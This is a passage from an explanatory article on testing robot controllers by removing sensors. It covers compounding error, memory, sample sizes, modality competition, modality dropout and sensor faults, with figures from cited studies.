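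Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is a milder test, and its results are also evidence that models don't generally ignore instructions, since a model that did would be unaffected by the new wording. In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording lowered success by an average of 25 points across ten models, and by 50 points for OpenVLA, although they conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports steep drops in LIBERO-Goal for every model it tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) likewise finds that language influences the models' actions, and suggests that LIBERO's fixed layouts make this influence look smaller than it is elsewhere.

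A model that understood a paraphrased instruction would perform just as well as with the original, so sensitivity to wording does not show understanding. The size of the effect also depends on the test. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success with paraphrased instructions ranged from 51 to 82 per cent between models, and a second test of reworded instructions gave conflicting results.

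## How do movement, memory and small samples affect the result?

Most of these experiments report a success rate, and a robot succeeds or fails only after hundreds of small movements, each of which changes what it senses next. Suppose the cup-lifting gripper loses its camera, reaches 5 millimetres too far to the left and knocks the cup over. The cup is now lying on its side, a situation that was not in the gripper's training. The measured drop in success rate includes both the first error, which the missing image caused, and any later errors caused by the fallen cup, which a gripper with a camera would not have knocked over.

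Researchers call this build-up compounding error. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes it with a simple model, in which a robot has some chance of an error at each step and every error raises that chance. Suppose the chance starts at 1 per cent with all sensors and 2 per cent without the camera, and each error adds 2 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the robot makes an average of 3.1 errors with all sensors and 6.2 without the camera. If errors did not build up, the averages would be 1 and 2, so only about one of the three extra errors comes directly from the missing information.

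Suh and colleagues found a similar delay when they tested the robot controller π0.5 with the wrist camera's picture frozen from the start of an attempt. They compared the direction of the arm's movements with that in normal attempts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The typical value was 1.00 during the first 20 steps, or one second, but −0.10 by steps 50 to 79, and the arm never completed the task. By then the frozen picture was out of date, and the arm was also somewhere it would not normally have been.

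### Recorded data and live trials

An experimenter can replay recorded moments with and without the channel and compare the movements the agent proposes. The agent doesn't move during the replay, so an error at one moment cannot affect the next. Suh and colleagues did this by blacking out both cameras at fixed moments. The gripper commands changed substantially in the version of π0.5 without joint readings, and less in the version with them. This is evidence that joint readings steady the gripper's next action. Only a live trial can show whether the arm would finish the task or recover from a mistake.

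Tests on recorded drives can disagree considerably with tests in which the robot steers by its own estimates. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, simulated a wheeled robot that followed a path using biased wheel readings and occasional sightings of landmarks. Adding one learned correction to the wheel-based position estimate reduced its error on recorded drives by 78 per cent, from 1.50 to 0.33 metres. When the robot steered by the corrected estimate, its distance from the path fell by only 13 per cent, from 1.05 to 0.91 metres.

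One study compared six ways of estimating position under 24 sensing conditions. The method with the lowest error on recorded drives was also the best for live driving in 19 conditions. In a second test, each method ran for two seconds without landmarks, and the method that did best was also the best for live driving in only 6 conditions. The robot kept receiving landmark readings in most live drives, so it seldom needed the ability that the second test measured.

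*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports four robot-arm training runs whose errors on recorded data differed by about 1 per cent. In live tests, the four arms started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. A controller that outputs no movement makes only a small error at one recorded moment, but in a live trial it may keep the arm still until time runs out.

Combining the methods can separate the effect of missing information from the effect of the errors that follow. The experimenter lets the gripper work without its camera for two seconds and then restores the image. If the gripper recovers, it needed the information but had not yet made errors it couldn't correct. If it still fails, its earlier errors have put it in a position that it cannot handle even with a camera.

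### Making up for a loss by behaving differently

An agent can also compensate for a lost sensor by moving more slowly, pressing harder or touching things more often, and its success rate may not show these changes. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) describes people with anaesthetised fingertips who could still see their hands. They picked up some objects, but used excessive and poorly judged force and dropped others. A gripper that squeezed harder after losing its touch sensors might handle steel mugs well but crush paper cups.

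Slower movement can also distort a safety measure. A robot that hits one obstacle every 50 metres has 1.2 collisions a minute at 1 metre per second and 0.6 at half that speed. Kotian and colleagues counted collisions per minute in their forest tests. That measure would make the slower robot look twice as safe, even though it has the same number of collisions per metre.

Not every change in behaviour is compensation. When Suh and colleagues blacked out π0.5's wrist camera, the average size of its movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and the share of steps in which it touched the wrong objects fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent. Its success rate also fell, from 95 to 21 per cent, so the arm was touching the wrong objects less often because it was doing less of the task.

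Slowing down can even cause a failure. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) tested a controller that stores 32 pictures spread evenly over an attempt. Pauses of 1.5 seconds filled part of this memory with pictures of nothing happening, and the controller then overestimated how much of the task it had done. Success returned to normal when the researchers kept the pause out of its memory. A time limit can also make a slow attempt fail. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, gave robot arms 30 seconds to put a ball in a basket and counted a ball still in the gripper as a failure.

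Having a sensor also doesn't guarantee that an agent will search with it. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), two controllers with touch sensors failed to search by touch in a task that called for it, as did the versions with only vision.

Experimenters should record speed, force, contacts and time as well as success. They can then repeat the test without the sensor, under both a normal time limit and a generous one. If a gripper without its camera succeeds only with extra time, and uses that time to feel for a cup, it compensates through its behaviour.

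### Memory and the length of the loss

An agent can act for a while on what it remembers, so losing a sensor briefly tests something different from losing it permanently. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, studied brief loss in a simulated robot arm that defended an air hockey goal and lost track of the puck for up to half a second. Some shots came in pairs that looked identical when tracking stopped but were heading for opposite sides of the goal. A controller without memory responds to both in the same way, so it must miss at least one.

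The researchers also erased the trained controller's memory at the moment it lost the puck. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, this reduced saves from 96.0 to 50.2 per cent. Erasing the memory while the puck was visible had no effect, so the erasure did no lasting damage. Saves after an ordinary loss of tracking depended on remembered sightings, which would have been little help if the puck had stayed hidden for a minute.

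Scattered losses are easier still to handle. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) withheld all of a simulated robot's readings at randomly chosen steps. With half of the readings missing, controllers with memory kept 65 to 80 per cent of their best performance, while those without kept 10 to 30 per cent. But if each reading has an even chance of being missing, this is quite unlike losing a sensor for half the task, because an average gap lasts only two steps and only one gap in 512 lasts ten steps or more.

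Some sensor losses have no effect because they begin and end before the controller next takes in readings. In the simulations by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 carried out five movements, lasting a quarter of a second in total, before it took in new readings. One of the controllers that Cowling tested carried out 100 movements at a time. That takes 3.3 seconds at the 30 frames a second of its training recordings, and cutting the camera only within that time would change nothing.

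The result also depends on when the loss happens. Suh and colleagues introduced camera faults either at the start of an attempt or shortly after the gripper closed. The table gives π0.5's success rates, each from 150 attempts.

| Fault | From the start | After the gripper closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Outside camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% |
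| Outside camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% |

The late faults usually did less harm, but memory may not be the reason, since an arm that already holds the object has less left to do. The frozen outside camera was an exception, possibly because its picture kept showing the arm where it had closed its gripper.

An experimenter should vary when the sensor loss starts and how long it lasts. For the cup-lifting gripper, the camera could go dark as the arm sets off, just before contact or after the fingers close, and stay dark for 0.2 seconds, 1 second, 5 seconds or the rest of the attempt. If performance holds up for about a second and then falls, the gripper was probably relying on memory or on movements planned in advance. The level at which performance settles is better evidence of what the other senses can do. Clearing the memory at the start of the loss in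 some attempts would help show how much memory contributed.

### When removing a sensor speeds up the controller

Removing a device can change more than the information an agent receives. Taking a camera off a robot's wrist makes the arm lighter, and turning off image processing frees computing time. *Adaptation through prediction* (Meo, Franzese and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a controller that predicted an arm's sensor readings, compared them with the actual readings, and set the torque of the motors to reduce the difference. One version used joint angles and a camera, and another used joint angles and the position of the hand.

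Removing vision from the first version sped up its control loop from 120 to 1,000 cycles a second, and the arm moved much more smoothly. The typical error in the joint angles was 0.00318 radians with vision and 0.00321 without it. The researchers concluded that accuracy did not change significantly, but they report no statistical test for this comparison. Removing the hand position from the other version raised its error by 31 per cent, from 0.00309 to 0.00404 radians.

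The nearly unchanged error in the first version doesn't show that the joint readings compensated for the camera. Losing vision may have made the arm less accurate while the faster loop made it more accurate by about the same amount. Or the camera may have contributed little, since the task was to reach given joint angles, which the joint sensors measure directly.

Running the version without vision at 120 cycles a second would separate the effect of losing visual information from the effect of running faster. The simplest way to do this is to leave the image processing on and discard its output. The opposite test, which the paper's remarks suggest, is to keep vision and use a faster graphics processor.

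The removal tests also used accurate joint readings, which is when a second sense helps least. In a separate test, Meo and colleagues added noise to the joint readings. The camera version then had an error of 0.00238 radians, compared with 0.00303 and 0.00491 for two earlier controllers without vision. This suggests that vision helps when the joint readings are poor, although the controllers also differed in other ways. However, the camera version did better with noise than without it, so errors may vary a good deal between runs.

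### How many attempts an interaction term needs

A success rate from a few attempts is imprecise, and an interaction term, which combines four success rates, is more so. If the true success rate is *p*, the variance of the rate observed over *n* attempts is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.25/*n* when *p* is 50 per cent. With independent attempts, the variances of the four rates add up to 1/*n*. The 95 per cent margin is therefore:

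*margin = 1.96 / √n*

The table gives the margins in percentage points for success rates near 50 per cent.

| Attempts per condition | One success rate | Loss from one removal | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 | ±44 | ±62 |
| 30 | ±18 | ±25 | ±36 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±14 | ±20 |
| 384 | ±5 | ±7 | ±10 |

With 30 attempts per condition, an interaction of 30 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points takes 384 attempts in each of four conditions, or 1,536 in all, which is more than the 1,340 that Cowling scored over 17 days.

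*RoboLab* (2026) and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) both recommend about 100 attempts to estimate a single success rate with a margin of 10 points. When Cowling tested the same trained controllers twice, the results differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, random variation alone would produce an average difference of 1.8.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends paired trials, in which every condition uses the same starting positions. This usually reduces the margin of error because easy and hard positions affect all the conditions alike. The survey also describes a test that lets researchers stop once the evidence is sufficient, which reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. Researchers who stop when the result looks good, without such a test, will find false effects too often.

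The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Suh and colleagues found that a version of π0.5 without joint readings dropped objects in 28.7 per cent of attempts with a black wrist image and 6.7 per cent with a frozen one. If the 150 attempts in each condition were treated as independent, the interval for the difference would run from about 14 to 30 percentage points. Suh and colleagues accounted for the attempts coming from only ten tasks, and their interval runs from 8 to 39 points. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) similarly advises researchers to count whole runs rather than jobs when a robot does one job after another without a reset, because each job starts from the state the last one left.

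### Variation between training runs

More attempts with one trained agent improve the estimate for that agent only. Differences between training runs are much larger in some studies than in others. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two models five times each and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.5 points in their success rates. In the study where four arms started moving in 2 to 10 out of 10 attempts, the variation was much larger than chance between attempts can easily explain.

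Suppose success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Testing one agent 384 times estimates the average agent's success rate with a margin of error of about 20 points. Testing eight agents 48 times each takes the same number of attempts and reduces the margin to 8.5 points.

Removing sensors after training largely cancels out differences in general skill, but one agent may have learned to switch to touch while another ignores it. The experimenter should therefore calculate the interaction term for each agent and report how much it varies across agents.

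When sensors are removed before training, the interaction is harder to measure because each condition has its own agents, and the differences between them do not cancel. If the standard deviation between agents is 10 points and each condition has one agent, the interaction term has a margin of error of 39 points, even with unlimited attempts per agent. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes 16 agents per condition, or 64 across the four conditions.

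Yang and colleagues trained only one arm per condition, which weakens their evidence that touch and a wrist camera can replace each other. If results varied by 10 points between training runs, the margin of error on their largest interaction term, −38 points in the bag task, would be about 45 points. In that task, the arm with touch succeeded less often when it also had a wrist camera. They could not explain this, but a poor training run is one possible reason.

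### Floors and ceilings

A floor on the score can create a false interaction, just as a ceiling can. Suppose losing either of two sensors always divides a gripper's odds of success by 9, and losing both divides them by 81. Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 per cent success rate. Only the difficulty of the cups changes across the three rows below.

| Cups | Both sensors | Without the first | Without the second | Neither | Interaction |
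|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.8% | 90% | 90% | 50% | −31 |
| Medium | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Hard | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | +31 |

The sensors seem to replace each other with easy cups and complement each other with hard ones. With hard cups, removing one sensor already brings the score close to its minimum, so removing the second can lower it only a little. The experimenter should adjust the task to keep scores away from the minimum and maximum, and also calculate the interaction from the log odds, which makes it zero in every row of this example. An interaction that keeps its sign at several levels of difficulty and on both scales is much better evidence.

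The usual margin of error is also unreliable when the observed success rate is at or near 0 or 100 per cent. If an agent fails all ten attempts, its observed success rate is 0 and the variance formula gives a margin of 0, as if failure were certain. *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact intervals in these cases. For 0 successes in 10 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 28 per cent.

Measures finer than success rate can reveal a sensor's effect even when every attempt fails. In tests on a real arm by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 failed all ten attempts with a black wrist-camera image, both with joint readings and without them. But without the readings, the arm typically came within 0.007 radians of a joint's limit, compared with 0.167 radians with them.

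## Why do trained agents depend on one sense, and can training change that?

Training runs can differ in which sense the agent learns to use, as well as in how skilful it becomes. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave image and video classifiers two identical copies of each input. Many of the trained networks still relied mainly on one copy, and which one varied between runs. An experimenter who removed the copies one at a time might find that one is essential and the other useless, then retrain the network and find the opposite.

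### Why one channel gets ahead

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error between the network's prediction and the right answer. Suppose the cup-lifting gripper has to lower its hand 10 centimetres, and its controller adds together contributions from the camera and the joint angles. Both inputs show the distance, but the joint readings are numbers twice as large. A small change to the joints' weight therefore moves the hand twice as far as the same change to the camera's weight. Gradient descent also changes the joints' weight twice as fast, so the joints' contribution grows four times as fast as the camera's.

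If both weights start at zero, the joint readings contribute 8 centimetres and the camera 2 by the time the total reaches the correct 10. Learning then stops because the error is zero. The gripper lowers its hand 8 centimetres without its camera and only 2 without its joint readings. A gripper trained with the camera alone would have learned to lower its hand the full 10.

Wu and colleagues call this the greedy learner hypothesis: a network comes to rely on the channel it learns from fastest and then stops learning to use the others. They tested it on networks with one branch per channel, where the branches exchange information. To measure how much a branch depended on the other channel, they replaced the information it received from that channel with an average:

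*dependence = (accuracy with live information − accuracy with the average) / accuracy with live information*

In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the colour branch lost 63 per cent of its accuracy without live depth information. The depth branch lost 1 per cent without live colour.

How much this imbalance matters depends on the data. In one dataset of handwritten digits, colour indicated the digit in the training images but hardly at all in the test images. A network given both coloured and grey images scored 45 per cent, while one given only the grey images scored 99 per cent. When Wu and colleagues monitored which channel was learning more slowly and gave it extra training, the two-channel network's score rose to 91 per cent. Giving extra training to a randomly chosen channel raised it to only 74 per cent. On a gesture dataset, the ordinary two-channel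 network already did slightly better than the best single-channel one (79.8 against 77.6 per cent), and extra training for the slower channel added almost nothing.

Chance can decide which channel gets ahead. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Modality Competition* for a simplified network that processes two channels separately and adds the results. Early in training, the network's rate of improvement on a channel rises more than proportionally with how well it has already learned that channel. For instance, if the rate rises with the square of what the network has learned, and two channels start at 0.010 and 0.011, the weaker is still at about 0.10 when the stronger reaches 1. Random starting weights can supply that small initial lead, so even a channel with a much weaker signal has some chance of getting ahead.

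The network then makes no errors on its training examples, so its neglect of one channel shows up only on new examples. Suppose the camera is uninformative in 2 per cent of cases and touch in 10 per cent, and the network learns to rely on the camera 70 per cent of the time and on touch otherwise. The proof implies an error rate of about 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a network with only a camera.

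The proof covers small networks that start from random weights, but many robot controllers start from networks already trained on pictures and text. More recent experiments still show the effect in larger classifiers. In *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), vision reached 53.4 per cent accuracy when trained alone but stayed below 48 per cent when trained with sound.

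Researchers disagree about whether to train channels one at a time or together. *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025) starts with the strongest channel and uses what the network learns from it to guide the next. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) argues that the first phase of training determines whether a network can combine its channels, so it recommends training on all of them from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) supports joint training at a much larger scale. It compared all six orders of learning language, image understanding and image generation, and none matched joint training on visual tasks. The choice also matters for robots, because adding touch to a finished camera controller means training vision first and touch second.

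### Joint readings that hold back vision

Robot controllers show the same imbalance between vision and proprioception. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, report that controllers with a camera and readings of the gripper's position and opening did 15.8 per cent worse than controllers with only a camera. To find out when the extra readings did harm, they had a camera-only controller carry out a simulated assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its movements with those proposed by the controller that used both inputs. This noticeably worsened performance when the arm was locating its target or fitting the parts together, but made little difference when the arm was moving steadily.

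They trace this to the speed of learning. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels of the camera image change, but the sensor reading for how far it is open falls from 1 to 0. Training can reduce the agent's error faster by using that reading than by using the image. But the reading contains no information about where the target is, and the targets moved between tests while the gripper always started in the same place.

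Their remedy slows learning from the body readings when the arm changes from one movement to another. If the software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a moment belongs to such a change, the part of the network that processes those readings learns from it at a fifth of the usual rate, before a further adjustable factor is applied. Controllers trained this way did better than those with only a camera, so the readings were useful and ordinary training had made poor use of them. The training method, rather than the sensor, may also explain why robots trained without position readings coped better with a new table height.

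### Copying one's own past movements

A signal that an agent learns quickly does more harm when it is a result of the right action rather than a reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to drive by imitating recordings of a human driver. The camera sees the road, including any pedestrians, and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the controller learns to brake when the light is on. When the controller drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so nothing prompts the controller to brake. A controller trained with the dashboard covered has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

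An agent's own previous movement is a similar signal, because people mostly keep doing what they were doing. If a driver presses or releases the brake 10 times in 1,000 recorded moments, a controller that repeats the last action is right 99 per cent of the time. But if it starts with the brake on, it never moves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

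De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of controllers for several simple tasks and video games, showing it in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Controllers with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, the controllers with the extra input predicted the recorded moves better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of simulated driving, in which a car without a record of its recent path drove 86 per cent farther than one with it and had about half as many collisions (3.4 against 6.5, with wide variation).

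These comparisons are all between separately trained controllers. Removing the previous action from a controller that already copies it could easily make it perform worse, since it has never learned to respond to anything else.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy makes ablation a stage of training. They trained a single controller while hiding random subsets of its inputs. The controller also received a signal marking which inputs were hidden. They then ran it with different subsets, recorded the reward for each, and used the rewards to estimate how much each input helped or hurt. This estimate treats the inputs' effects as additive, so it could be wrong for two inputs that substitute for each other. Later methods avoid the trial runs or use other information. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) directs a controller towards the relevant parts of the image using records of where human demonstrators looked.

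### One confident wrong channel

A channel that is useful overall can also cause some wrong decisions. In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the term "modality sabotage" for cases where a confident error in one channel overrides correct evidence in the others. They studied language models that identify a speaker's emotion in video clips. The models judged the words, voice and picture separately, then together, and gave each possible emotion a confidence score of up to 100. The researchers added up the scores for each emotion and chose the one with the highest total.

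Suppose the words give 45 points to joy and 40 to surprise, the picture gives 40 to joy and 35 to sadness, and the voice gives 95 to anger. If we leave out the combined judgement, anger beats joy by 95 to 85, although joy scored highest in both the words and the picture. If the speaker is joyful, removing the voice corrects the answer.

Zhang and colleagues call a channel a potential saboteur when it assigns at least 70 per cent of its points to a wrong answer, and a successful saboteur when that answer also becomes the final one. They acknowledge that even a successful saboteur may not have caused the error, because other channels may have supported the same answer. Removing the channel and repeating the decision would directly test whether it did.

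In their experiments, voice was the input that most often led the models to wrong answers, and words contributed most to correct ones. Asking the models to rate the quality of each input and weighting the scores accordingly did not help overall, and in one test it lowered accuracy by 8 points. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) found a milder form of interference in reasoning problems. When one input held the decisive fact and the others held distractions, models did worse than when everything was written as text, but better than when everything was shown as images.

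Neither study involved robots, and Zhang and colleagues combined separate judgements by a fixed rule, whereas a robot controller learns how to combine its channels. But the pen-holding robot that succeeded at a new table height only without its overhead camera fits the description. A channel that misleads an agent only occasionally is easy to miss when an experimenter averages over many attempts.

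### Hiding channels during training

In modality dropout, the training software hides whole channels at random, so the network cannot always reduce its error through the same one. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, mention earlier uses in gesture recognition, navigation and the animation of talking faces. For the gripper, training would go like this:

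1. The software takes a recorded moment, with its camera image, joint readings and correct movement.
2. It draws a random number to decide whether to hide a channel, and replaces the hidden channel with zeros or a "missing" token.
3. The controller proposes a movement from what is left.
4. The software compares this with the correct movement and adjusts the weights.
5. It repeats the procedure with new moments and new random numbers. In normal use, it hides nothing.

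The gripper lowered its hand 8 centimetres because of its joint readings and 2 because of its camera. When the joint readings are hidden, it lowers its hand only 2 centimetres, 8 too few. Training can reduce that error only by increasing the camera's contribution.

In the same example, hiding channels during training can make the controller overshoot when both work. Suppose a third of the examples have both channels, a third lack the camera and a third lack the joint readings. If the controller can only add two fixed contributions, the average squared error is smallest when each is 6.7 centimetres. With one channel missing, the hand stops 3.3 centimetres too high. With both working, the controller sends it 3.3 centimetres too low and it hits the table. Hiding each channel in only 5 per cent of examples cuts the overshoot to 0.3 centimetres, but either channel alone then lowers the hand only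 5.1 of the 10 centimetres needed.

A larger network can avoid this trade-off by learning to respond differently when a channel is missing, like the controller that uses the camera if there is an image and the joints otherwise. The network needs a reliable sign that the channel is missing, and enough capacity and training to learn both responses. The forest robot MAMMOTH learned with this kind of dropout, but its results do not show how much the dropout helped because there was no version trained without it for comparison.

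Dropout also cannot supply information that the other channels lack. A gripper trained with dropout still cannot find a red cup among blue ones by touch, because touch does not detect color. Similarly, when Proca and colleagues trained small networks with neurons hidden at random, the networks that had to compare two inputs still failed quickly after losing the neurons that combined them.

### Targeted Modality Dropout

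Ordinary modality dropout hides a channel without regard to which one the network depends on. Shikada and colleagues designed a method that hides the dominant channel, and tested it on a real two-armed robot. The robot received images from three cameras, a written instruction and readings of its motor currents, which rise when an arm pushes against something. The controller planned movements in short sequences called chunks.

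The method estimates dependence on each channel from the transformer's attention weights. For each output, the network gives every input token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers averaged these weights over the whole part of the network that generates movement and added them up by channel. If image tokens receive 0.80 of the weight, motor currents 0.15 and the instruction 0.05, vision is the dominant channel, with a dependence of 0.80.

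At each training step, the software zeroes the tokens of the channel that was dominant in the previous step in a randomly chosen share of the examples. That share rises from zero to 60 per cent by step 60,000 and returns to zero over the last 60,000 of 300,000 steps, so training ends with every channel present.

The researchers also changed the quantity that training minimises:

*loss = movement error − 0.001 × H*

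*H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)*

Here *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are the three channels' shares of attention, and *H* is their entropy, which measures how evenly the attention is spread. *H* is 1.10 when each channel gets a third of the attention, and 0.23 when one gets 95 per cent and the other two get 2.5 per cent each. Subtracting *H* therefore slightly rewards the controller for balanced attention.

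Shikada and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with random dropout. In the vision-loss test, they hid all three cameras during a random 10 per cent of chunks. The table gives successes out of five trials per task.

| Task | Ordinary, all sensors | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, all sensors | Targeted, vision loss | Random, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
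| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Total out of 30** | **14** | **2** | **15** | **15** | **4** |

With ordinary training, brief losses of vision caused 12 more failures, while with targeted dropout the total number of failures did not change. The researchers did not test random dropout with vision loss, because it did so badly with all sensors working.

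### How much of the result is due to the targeting?

Without vision, the ordinary controller succeeded 2 times and the targeted controller 15, a difference too large to dismiss as luck in the trials. The ordinary controller also did worse on every task when it lost vision. However, five trials are too few to judge any one task reliably. The targeted controller's total stayed at 15 when it lost vision, but it gained two successes on the plug and lost one each on the towel and the paper. Losing vision is unlikely to make pulling out a plug easier, so the gain is probably chance. The researchers also don't report repeating the training, and another run might have produced different strengths.

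Training a controller to rely less on vision may make it worse at tasks that require precise vision, such as gripping a small zipper tab. With every sensor working, the targeted controller failed to grasp the tab in all five trials, while the ordinary controller closed the zipper three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that reduced reliance on vision explains the failures, but they do not claim to have established this.

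The comparison with random dropout does not isolate the effect of choosing the dominant channel, because the random method also trained without the entropy term. The two methods also hid channels at different rates. The targeted method chose vision in 51 per cent of steps, motor currents in 45 and the instruction in 5, while the random method chose each a third of the time. At the peak dropout rate, the targeted method hid vision in about 31 per cent of examples and the random method in only 20, so too much hidden vision cannot explain why random dropout failed with all sensors present. The cause might be the missing entropy term, the more frequent loss of the instruction or a poor training run. Training four controllers, with targeted or random dropout and with or without the entropy term, would separate the effect of the entropy term from that of the choice of channel. A fifth controller,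 trained with the entropy term alone, would show whether dropout is needed at all.

In the fifth controller, the entropy term had already brought the attention shares to 0.29 for the instruction, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for motor currents before dropout began. Dropout lowered vision's share to 0.19, but the final shares, after dropout ended, were the same as before it started. With random dropout, vision's share ended at 0.95. The fifth controller's final balance may therefore come entirely from the entropy term.

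Attention is in any case a doubtful measure of reliance. A token's effect depends on its content as well as its weight. If the image tokens have a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and the motor currents have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the currents determine the whole result. The network also mixes images and instruction before the software measures attention, so tokens counted as language contain visual information. And since training directly rewards balanced attention, the network could learn to spread its attention without changing what it uses. Hiding each channel from the trained controller and measuring the change in its movements would be a better test.

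It is also unclear whether another sense took over from vision. Nine in ten blackouts lasted a single chunk, and 90 per cent of all chunks still had images, so the controller only had to avoid drastic actions during the brief gaps. The recorded commands fit this explanation. When a chunk planned without vision arrived, the commands jumped by an average of 0.039 for the ordinary controller and 0.022 for the targeted one, in the same arbitrary units. The targeted controller was also trained with zeroed images throughout, while the ordinary controller was not, so some of the ordinary controller's 12 extra failures may come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than the loss of vision.

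One further test would be to give an ordinary controller a rule to hold still during a blackout. If it then did as well as the targeted controller, the benefit would come from avoiding sudden movements. Another test would be to hide the motor currents from the targeted controller. If it failed when they were hidden during blackouts but not when they were hidden at other times, the currents would be compensating for vision. Shikada and colleagues did not test a lasting loss of vision, in which holding still would not be enough.

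### Filling in a missing camera from stored examples

Another way to prepare for a loss is to reconstruct the missing input without changing the controller. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) does this with a library of recorded demonstrations. When a camera is missing, the software finds the demonstrations that best match the remaining camera's data and the instruction, and blends their data for the missing camera into a substitute. It then uses the completed input to select a demonstration and replays the recorded movements.

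The method was tested in simulation on three groups of LIBERO tasks, with one camera missing throughout each attempt. The comparison columns give the success rates of a controller called BESO-ACT, trained with and without modality dropout.

| Tasks and missing camera | Retrieval | BESO-ACT | BESO-ACT with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, outside camera | 70.0% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| Goal, wrist camera | 70.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
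| Object, outside camera | 73.3% | 20.4% | 0.4% |
| Object, wrist camera | 67.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Spatial, outside camera | 54.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Spatial, wrist camera | 44.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Retrieval did far better than either, and better than the strongest earlier method, which reached at most 29.5 per cent. Modality dropout made BESO-ACT worse in five of the six conditions, so hiding channels in training does not reliably help an agent cope with losing them.

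The advantage of retrieval is hard to interpret because the robot chooses a demonstration at the start and replays it without using the cameras again, while the other controllers had to act on incomplete images at every step. LIBERO's scenes also vary little, and the instruction was always available, so a program that ignored both cameras and replayed any demonstration with the same instruction might do nearly as well. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia report no such test. They also give no success rate with both cameras working, so the size of the loss is unknown.

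Their claim that the method needs no retraining is true only in the sense that the controller does not have to learn anything new when a camera fails. The researchers still train a separate search procedure for each camera beforehand. Shikada and colleagues' method also needs no retraining when the loss occurs. The greater difference is that their robot keeps responding to what happens, while a replayed demonstration cannot correct for a cup that has moved.

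### The same robot, a different answer

The two-armed robot tolerated brief losses of vision with the targeted controller but not with the ordinary one. The robot, its sensors and its tasks were the same, so the difference came from the controller. An experimenter who tested only one controller could mistake its result for a fact about the robot's hardware or about what the tasks require.

If an agent fails after losing its camera, that does not show that the task requires one, because training may never have given the agent a reason to use its other inputs. Before concluding that touch cannot replace a camera, an experimenter should train other agents with the camera sometimes hidden, and try more than one way of hiding it.

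An ablation study should report how the agent was trained as carefully as it reports which sensor was removed. It should state whether a channel was ever hidden during training, how often, and what value replaced it. It should also state whether parts of the network were pretrained on one channel, and how many separately trained agents gave the same result.

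## Does an agent that survives an ablation also survive a real sensor failure?

An agent that keeps working when an experimenter removes its camera may still fail when the camera breaks. Removing a camera only takes away information, but a broken camera can also supply false readings, which the controller may act on. Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Detect, Reject, Correct*, point out that "even broken sensors can return valid values", so a robot may have no sign that anything is wrong. The table gives examples for the cup-lifting gripper.

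| Fault | What the controller receives |
|---|---|
| Frozen image | A sharp picture of where the cup was some seconds ago |
| Drift | Touch readings that creep upwards until the empty pads read 2 newtons |
| Delay | A picture 0.2 seconds old. If the hand moves at 25 centimetres a second, it is already 5 centimetres from where the picture shows it. |
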